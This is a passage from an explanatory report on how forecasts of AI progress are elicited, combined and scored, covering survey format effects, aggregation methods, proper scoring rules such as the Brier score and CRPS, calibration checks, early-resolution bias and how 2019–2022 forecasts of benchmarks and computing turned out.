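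| Year for a fixed probability | By the end of which year is a score of 80% as likely as not? | 2028 |
| Percentiles of a score | What are your 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for the top score at the end of 2027? | 60%, 70% and 80% |
| Full curve | How likely is a score of 80% by the end of each year? | 20% for 2027, 50% for 2028, 72% for 2029, and so on |

Ana's answers agree because she works them all out from one set of beliefs, which real respondents seem not to do. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents how likely an event was within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second group's.

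The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally. Fixed probabilities alone would have given about 2040, and fixed years alone about 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing two surveys means little unless they used the same format. Fixed years also gave later dates in the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

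"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports an even larger gap between the 50% date for machines that can do every task, 2047, and the 50% date for machines that can do every occupation, 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only whether the machines could do the work.

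A percentage given by a forecaster is not always the probability of an event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The average expert said 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, as the comments on *Introducing LEAP* record. The two quantities can differ widely. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%.

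### Fitting a curve through a few points

Few people will state a probability for every year, so researchers ask for three points and fit a curve. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, in which the chance that the event happens around t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ).

The shape k determines how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. When k is 2, the chance that the event has happened by year t is

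F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 17 and 90% within 40. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 10 is a close enough fit, giving 9%, 51% and 91%. The curve can also be used to estimate probabilities the respondent didn't give, such as 26% within 10 years and 71% within 25.

The accuracy of those extra answers depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A gamma curve is smooth, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks everything depends on one model due next spring. It also approaches 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. They also had to discard answers in which the probability of an event having happened went down over time, a mistake that 196 people made.

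Percentiles of a score have the same problem at the extremes. LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which leaves half of the forecaster's probability outside the stated range. If those percentiles are 60%, 70% and 80%, a bell curve fitted to them gives about a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A Cauchy curve, which has heavier tails, also fits all three percentiles exactly but gives about 12%.

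### Who answers, and what they gain from being right

AI forecasts have come from four main kinds of exercise:

| Design | Forecasters | What they can earn | What they learn from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | $50 for answering | Nothing |
| Prediction sites | Anyone who signs up | Prizes, points or trading profits | Comments and the current crowd forecast |
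| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts | Prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments | Arguments and forecasts, over months of discussion |
| LEAP, since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | A fee per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations | Group results after the surveys |

Grace and colleagues offered the survey's $50 payment to one of two small pilot groups, and that group responded at a substantially higher rate. The payment did not depend on how carefully people answered.

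Prediction sites pay for accuracy, sometimes in a way that discourages honesty. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, may give a $50 gift certificate each quarter to its most accurate forecaster. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that paying everyone according to a proper scoring rule encourages truthful forecasts, but a single prize for the best score distorts them. If ten people all believe an event has a 60% chance and all say so, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them says 100% while the others still say 60%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 60%. Sites can also reward good forecasters with game-like scores and reputation, as *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) describes in the case of Metaculus.

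*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that participants in the persuasion tournament typically spent dozens of hours on it.

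Organisers cannot wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Under this method, forecasters also predict what other forecasters will say and earn more for coming close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring did as well as those whose pay came from a proper scoring rule, and a control group did worse than either.

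That trial doesn't show that the method works for distant dates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known each other's opinions without knowing more about the future.

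#### Selection

Only 15% of the authors invited to take the 2023 survey replied. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI's future wouldn't be especially likely to respond, and they found no large bias when they checked.

LEAP invited experts from among top-cited researchers, economists, and staff of AI companies and policy organisations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, were 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for these differences. Correcting the first alone would mean giving respondents with ties to effective altruism a weight of 0.5 and everyone else about 1.2. The weighting made no meaningful difference to the group's forecasts, but it can't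 correct the results if the laboratory staff who declined hold different views from the few who accepted.

Asking the same people repeatedly also distinguishes changes of mind from changes in who answers. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's social impact from its first survey and could compare the two answers given by each of 264 experts and superforecasters. The surveys of published AI researchers drew on two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, so Grace and colleagues had to check separately that the new venues hadn't caused the shift in forecast dates.

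#### Discussion

The persuasion tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate groups and revised their answers. The organisers also had the two groups argue with each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce agreement.

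*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that tournament participants who disagreed did not materially change each other's views in four months. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming their views when they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. If so, debate should change more minds on benchmark questions that resolve within a year or two, though the tournament didn't test this directly.

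### Conditional questions

People who disagree about a distant outcome may agree about what would change their minds. A conditional question tests this by asking how likely one event is if another happens. For an outcome A and a test result E, a consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E).

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters gave the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This meant that effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

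| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The superforecasters' lower starting figure therefore seems to come mainly from doubt that AI will manage month-long research, and much less from doubt about what would follow if it did. For a superforecaster who gave both median answers and saw a 30% chance of AI reaching that standard, the formula implies only about a 4% chance of acceleration if AI falls short.

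The experts' median hardly changed. An expert whose answer hardly changed either already expects AI to reach the standard or thinks acceleration is about as likely without it, and we can't tell which from the medians.

Participants also considered AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench. Neither group thought this result would be very informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. A result is most useful as a condition when forecasters are unsure whether it will happen and would change their forecasts a lot if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute had studied this "value of information" for AI questions between May 2022 and October 2023.

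The two groups also gave probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap didn't close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so a better test of AI research ability would probably not settle their biggest disagreement.

With so few participants, one or two changed answers could have moved a median noticeably. Some participants also seem to have understood "acceleration" differently from METR, and the experts weren't a representative sample. The institute later asked the much larger LEAP panel questions about AI-driven research, as it describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

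Conditional forecasts also can't be checked for accuracy if the condition never occurs, and they don't measure cause and effect. If agents reach a high benchmark score early, there has probably been heavy investment in AI, which might speed up progress regardless of the score.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five people forecast the chance that a system will score at least 80% on Errand-100 by the end of 2027. Ana says 20%, Ben says 60%, and the others say 1%, 10% and 30%. Ben has the best record on earlier questions.

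| Method | Calculation | Group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 60) / 5 | 24% |
| Median | Middle of the five | 20% |
| Average of log-odds | Average of −4.60, −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41, which is −1.72 | 15% |
| Weighted mean, with Ben counted three times | (1 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 3 × 60) / 7 | 34% |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The organiser averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the average back into a probability with the logistic function σ. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%, so a small difference between low probabilities can change the combined forecast more than it would if the probabilities were averaged directly.

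Averaging forecasts in log-odds can give extreme answers too much weight. If one forecaster's answer changed from 1% to 0.01%, the combined forecast could fall from 15% to 7%, while the mean and median would barely change. A single answer of 0% would make the group forecast 0%, whatever the others thought. Organisers who use log-odds therefore need to set a lowest and highest permitted answer.

One high estimate can greatly raise the mean for an unlikely event. If four people say 1% and a fifth misreads the question and says 60%, the mean is about 13%. The median stays at 1%, which is why many organisers prefer it. But the median can jump when a group is split between low and high estimates. If three people say 5% and two say 90%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 90% if one person switches from 5% to 90%. Medians for several scenarios also may not add up to 100%, so LEAP uses means for those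 questions.

Weighting by past record works only if the record predicts accuracy on the new question. Here it would have made the forecast worse, because the final score was 78% and the event didn't happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews evidence that weighting can substantially improve accuracy, but treats its use on long-range questions as an open problem. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risks, so a good short-range record didn't favour either side.

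On the 38 questions settled by then, the tournament's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but they were not clearly more accurate than simply extending the existing trend.

#### Why a larger crowd may not help

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. If each forecast has an error with standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has an error with standard deviation

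s√(r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging forecasts from 100 people reduces the error to a tenth of one person's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 71%, and adding thousands more people makes almost no difference. Forecasters of AI agents are likely to have correlated errors because so many of them start from METR's chart. If the trend in that chart changes, most of them will be wrong in the same direction.

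How confident the group should be also depends on whether its members relied on the same evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, each finds a different, independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Multiplying the odds gives (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, so the group should be almost 99% sure. If they had all read the same chart, 70% would be right. The mean, the median and the log-odds average give 70% in both cases, so the organiser has to find out what evidence people used. Written explanations, which LEAP and the tournament both collected, help the organiser do this.

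#### Keeping the disagreement visible

A single group forecast hides how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues therefore also fit a curve to each expert's percentiles and average the curves. The variance of the resulting distribution has two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

If two people forecast a benchmark score with means of 40% and 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the total variance is 500, of which 100 comes from individual uncertainty and 400 from disagreement. Disagreement therefore accounts for four fifths of the spread. Across LEAP's questions, it accounted for 51% of the spread, and individual uncertainty accounted for 49%.

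Reporting only the median answer for each percentile leaves out most of the disagreement among forecasters. For the share of US work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while averaging their probability curves gave about 7% and 35%. The wider range better represents what the panel believes, but it isn't necessarily better calibrated, because averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce one that is too uncertain.

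### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction sites, including Manifold and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning and produce the final probability. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'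 median on market questions.

In the test behind this result, the p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a real difference could be too small for the test to detect.

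Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to this kind of comparison a few months earlier, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. On many questions, quick access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests many systems every two weeks, so one may win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be 64%. The benchmark also does not test some things superforecasters do well, such as working in teams, updating their forecasts and deciding which questions to ask.

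The July results weaken the objection about data, because superforecasters no longer have the clear lead on market questions that they had when Good Judgment wrote. The objection about the 2024 baseline is still reasonable, and the institute warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would make the comparison much fairer.

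Much less is known about how well these systems forecast AI progress. The July announcement gives no separate score for questions about AI progress, and superforecasters are a doubtful standard for judging answers to them, since they underestimated AI benchmark results by more than the experts did in the persuasion tournament. ForecastBench had not yet tested percentile forecasts, the usual format for forecasting benchmark scores, although the institute planned to add them in the autumn. An organiser could find out more by giving AI systems the same questions as the LEAP panel and recording the systems' answers before any results are known. The organiser could leave those answers out of the human median until the systems have a track record.

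## How forecasts are scored

An organiser needs a scoring rule to compare experts, superforecasters and AI systems. A scoring rule is a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. It also has to give people a reason to say what they believe, which some obvious formulas fail to do.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. She is about to roll a fair die and believes the chance of a six is about 17%. If she forecasts 17%, her average score is 0.72. She can raise it to 0.80 by exaggerating and forecasting 5%, because she then scores higher on the five rolls in six that aren't sixes.

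### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating something other than her true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to at least 1952.

The squared penalty that Ana and Ben received for their Errand-100 forecasts is the Brier score, and it is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p. Her penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so she expects

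q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first term is zero if she states p = q and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting honestly.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for all others, so higher is better. It is also strictly proper. METR maximises the same quantity when it fits its time-horizon curves, treating each curve as a forecast of which tasks the agent will pass.

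The two rules can give very different impressions of the same forecasts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%. The table compares their scores with what they would have received if no AI system had won gold:

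| | Brier, gold | Logarithmic, gold | Brier, no gold | Logarithmic, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 0.977² = 0.95 | ln 0.023 = −3.8 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Experts (8.6%) | 0.914² = 0.84 | ln 0.086 = −2.5 | 0.007 | −0.09 |

Both groups' Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible score, so the difference between them looks small. The difference in logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, which makes the gap 1.3 points. If both groups had given probabilities ten times lower, the logarithmic gap would still be 1.3, but the Brier gap would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.01.

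The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes, so a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The site only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one answer can't ruin a whole record. The Brier score is safer for a large survey in which some people will misread a question. The logarithmic score is better for rare, dangerous events, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters but barely changes the Brier score.

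The experts did better on the olympiad under both rules, but this is weak evidence about who judged the chances better in 2022, because an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times. On average, the experts' answer would score better than the superforecasters' only if the true chance was above about 5%.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

Benchmark questions usually ask for a score instead of a yes or no. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, treats such a forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and adds up their Brier penalties:

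CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy.

F(y) is the forecast probability that the result will be y or less, and x is the actual result. The term 1[y ≥ x] equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Ana simplifies her Errand-100 forecast to three equally likely scores, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the result is 78%:

| Thresholds | Ana's chance of a score above them | Did the score pass them? | Penalty |
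|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 2/3 | Yes | (1/3)² × 10 points = 1.1 |
| 70% to 78% | 1/3 | Yes | (2/3)² × 8 points = 3.6 |
| 78% to 80% | 1/3 | No | (1/3)² × 2 points = 0.2 |

Ana's CRPS is 4.9 percentage points, about three points lower than if she had given only her median of 70% without stating her uncertainty. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, which would have been 8 points.

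The logarithmic score also works for numeric forecasts, using the height of the forecast curve at the actual result, but it gives no credit for near misses. If the result is 78%, two forecasters who thought that equally unlikely, and nearly impossible, get the same very poor score even if one expected 76% and the other 20%.

For time horizons, it makes sense to take logarithms before calculating the CRPS. Otherwise a miss of 10 hours receives the same penalty whether the result is 12 hours or 200, and questions about long horizons dominate the average. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in doublings.

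Many surveys collect only a few percentiles. The pinball loss, also known as the quantile score, gives each percentile its own penalty. If a forecaster gives the value r for the percentile α (0.8 for the 80th) and the result is x, her penalty is

α(x − r) if the result is above r, and
(1 − α)(r − x) if it is below.

Ana's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were 60%, 70% and 80%. With a result of 78%, her penalties are 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, 0.5 × 8 = 4, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

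The unequal weights give Ana a reason to report the 80th percentile she actually believes. If she raises it by one point, her score worsens by 0.2 if the result is below it and improves by 0.8 if the result is above. These changes balance when a result below is four times as likely as one above, which is true at the 80th percentile.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend a related penalty for intervals. It equals the interval's width plus, if the result falls outside, a multiple of the distance from the result to the nearest end of the interval. For an 80% interval, the multiple is 10. If the result is 78%, an interval from 50% to 90% receives a penalty of 40 points for its width. An interval from 70% to 74% receives 44 points, 4 for its width and 40 for the miss. The penalty therefore discourages both vagueness and false precision.

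### Two checks of calibration

A poor average score doesn't reveal what is wrong with the forecasts. They may be too confident, too vague, or consistently too low.

The simplest check of calibration is to count how often forecasters' intervals contain the result. Epoch AI did this for the AI Digest survey, in which respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. The intervals contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. Each percentage is based on more than a hundred people's forecasts of a single outcome. If revenue had grown a little less, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the result.

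Testing one person's calibration takes many questions. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten independent results will fall inside her 80% intervals.

Counting hits also can't show whether someone's forecasts of progress tend to be too slow or too fast. To check this, the organiser records the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. The Errand-100 result of 78% fell at about the 74th percentile of Ana's forecast. Over many questions, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of a calibrated forecaster's distributions.

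*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes how to read a histogram of the percentiles at which actual results fell within their forecast distributions. Results piled up at both ends often mean that the forecasts were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. If the bars slope towards one side, the forecasts were biased. When the forecasts are of benchmark scores, too many results at high percentiles mean that the forecaster underestimated progress.

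Here are two imaginary forecasters who each answered 20 questions:

| Where the result fell | Calibrated forecaster | Forecaster who expects slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 10th percentile | 2 | 0 |
| 10th to 50th | 8 | 3 |
| 50th to 90th | 8 | 13 |
| Above the 90th | 2 | 4 |

Two forecasters each have 16 of 20 results inside their 80% intervals, so they look equally good when only interval coverage is checked. But 17 of the second forecaster's 20 results were above her median forecasts. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 17 or more results above the median about once in 800 times.

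Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this check to crowd forecasts on AI questions commissioned in 2019. He first reversed the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, such as error measures. The combined results were consistent with an even spread, but separating the questions by type showed opposite errors that had cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how fast computing power and the number of research papers would grow.

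An even spread of outcomes across a forecaster's percentiles doesn't show that the forecasts are useful. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster who ignored all current information and gave the same wide distribution 10,000 times. Outcomes were spread as evenly across her percentiles as across an ideal forecaster's, but her 90% intervals were about 40% wider and her average CRPS was worse (0.78, compared with 0.56). Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the narrowest of the calibrated forecasts.

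### Dates that haven't arrived

A forecast of when something will happen can stay open for decades, but an organiser can score part of it earlier. For example, Ana gave a 50% chance that an agent would reach 80% on Errand-100 by the end of 2028. If no agent has done so by then, the organiser can score that probability without waiting for an agent to reach 80%.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) merges all dates after the present into a single outcome, "later than now", and then applies an ordinary scoring rule. Ana put 50% of her probability on dates that have passed, which leaves 50% on "later than now", so her logarithmic score is ln 0.5, or −0.7. If Ben had put 85% on dates that have passed, he would score ln 0.15, or −1.9.

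A third forecaster, Carla, agrees with Ana about the years up to 2028 but thinks no agent will ever reach 80%. In 2028 she gets the same score as Ana, because nothing that has happened by then can test their different views of later years.

The cut-off date has to be the same whether or not the event has happened. *Countdown Regression* (2018), a paper on medical prediction, proposed a version of the CRPS that covered the whole curve if the event had happened, but only the part before the present if it hadn't. According to Jonkers and colleagues, later work showed that this rule need not be proper. Their version stops at the cut-off in both cases.

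*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provisionally scores each forecast on an unsettled question from a prediction site against the site's latest crowd forecast. This gives quick results, but until the question settles, it rewards agreement with the crowd even where the crowd is wrong.

### Why early results mislead

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows why scoring only resolved questions makes good forecasts look too low.

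If 100 independent events each have a 50% chance of happening within five years, spread evenly at 10 percentage points a year, a forecaster who says 50% for every one is correct. After a year, about ten events will have happened and their questions will have settled as "yes", but none can settle as "no" until the five years are over. Someone who scores only the settled questions will see ten forecasts of 50% and ten events, and wrongly conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated the pace of change.

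Even a few questions that settle before their deadlines can affect the results. Lehmann examined 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events happened, for a given forecast probability, by 1.47 percentage points.

His remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already happened. Better still, organisers can ask for probabilities across many dates, so they can score every forecast up to the same day. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting questions by how long they took to settle brings the bias back, because the group that settled quickly will contain the events that came sooner than expected.

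Tournament participants forecast the year AI would first win an olympiad gold medal, so the question could resolve in 2025 only if AI won. The result is fair evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress only if the analysis also includes the tournament's date questions that are still open, such as when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear.

The bias can also affect forecasters' behaviour. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can settle early only as "yes". If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the day of settlement, forecasters could raise their scores by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the question's whole planned life, with a score of zero for the time after an early settlement.

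Early rankings are also unreliable because the questions that settle first are mostly short-range, and a forecaster who is good at those may be worse at longer ranges. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April, after more questions had settled.

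### Compared with what?

A Brier score is meaningful only in comparison with what a simple method achieves on the same questions, so a score of 0.04 may be excellent or poor. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. One who says 1% for each of a hundred unlikely events, none of which happen, gets 0.0001 without any special knowledge.

A skill score expresses this comparison. For penalties whose best value is zero, it is

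skill = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty / baseline's average penalty).

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. Suppose Ana made her Errand-100 forecast in July 2027, when the record was 57%, up from 40% in January, and the result was 78%.

| Forecast | Predicted score | CRPS | Ana's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
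| No change | 57% | 21 points | 0.77 |
| Straight line | 74% | 4 points | −0.22 |
| S-curve | 73% | 5 points | 0.02 |
| Ana | 60%, 70% or 80% | 4.9 points | |

Ana does much better than the no-change forecast and slightly worse than a trend line. When scores are rising quickly, almost any forecaster can beat "no change", so a trend line is the more useful baseline for benchmark questions. "No change" is harder to beat on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute gives this as part of the reason individual participants in its tournament failed to beat the no-change forecast.

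Another common baseline is chance, meaning equal probability for every outcome in the allowed range. Prieto found that about 70% of the crowd forecasts he studied beat this baseline. Muehlbacher replied that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an equal-chances forecast only two times in three, because it scores worse when an unlikely total such as 2 or 12 comes up. The share of forecasts that beat chance can therefore make excellent forecasts look mediocre, and the average score is a better measure.

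The crowd's forecast is often the hardest baseline to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they had received with each question. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 entrants tested had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number tested. An entrant could have matched the price by copying it, so a good score on those questions alone doesn't show forecasting ability.

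### Five questions may be less than two tests

All these comparisons become more reliable with more questions, but only if the questions provide separate evidence, which benchmark questions often don't. When OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath jumped together, with FrontierMath rising from 2% to about 24%. Anyone who hadn't foreseen reasoning models was too low on both. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

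The effective sample size measures how many independent questions would give the same precision. If a forecaster answers n questions and any two of her errors have a correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The same mathematics limits the value of a larger crowd, with people in place of questions. For five questions with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent questions is 5/3, or about 1.7.

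| Questions | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in one year | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 in one year | 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 a year for four years | 20 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

These correlations are only illustrations. The formula uses the correlation between forecast errors, which may differ from the correlation between benchmark scores. A few years of surveys aren't enough to estimate the correlation between errors well.

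Still, even a moderate correlation weakens what looked like strong evidence. The forecaster with 17 of 20 results above her median seemed almost certain to be underestimating the pace of progress. But if all 20 questions covered the same year and her errors had a correlation of 0.5, her results would carry about as much information as two independent ones. With calibrated medians, two independent results would both fall above the median a quarter of the time.

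Correlated outcomes can distort a comparison between two people even when they forecast the same questions. If Ben expects fast progress everywhere and Ana expects slow progress everywhere, one breakthrough could make Ben the winner on all five benchmarks. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests giving each block of related events equal weight, so that adding near-copies of a question doesn't count the same success several times. Metaculus also adjusts the weights of highly correlated questions in its tournaments.

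Weighting makes the ranking fairer but adds no evidence. If errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.5, adding 15 benchmarks to a one-year survey of five raises the effective number of independent tests only from 1.7 to 1.9. Repeating the original five questions for three more years raises it to 6.7 if errors in different years are independent. They may not be, because a forecaster who misjudges the effect of a new training method one year may do so again the next.

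## How forecasts made from 2019 to 2022 turned out

The longest record of AI forecasts with known results comes from three exercises that began between 2019 and 2022. Hardly any agent benchmarks existed then, so the forecasts mostly cover question-answering tests and measures such as computing power. They are good evidence of how well people predict benchmark scores, but only indirect evidence about agents.

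### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto studied the crowd's forecast for each one when the question closed.

The crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

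One reading is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto sees problems with this reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Eli Lifland, who came 15th in the tournament, says in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he forgot about these seasonal swings in at least one round.

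The crowd's average logarithmic score on the AI questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. On this scale, a forecaster who gives every permitted answer the same probability scores 0. Prieto suggests that the AI questions were harder or attracted less careful work, despite the prize money.

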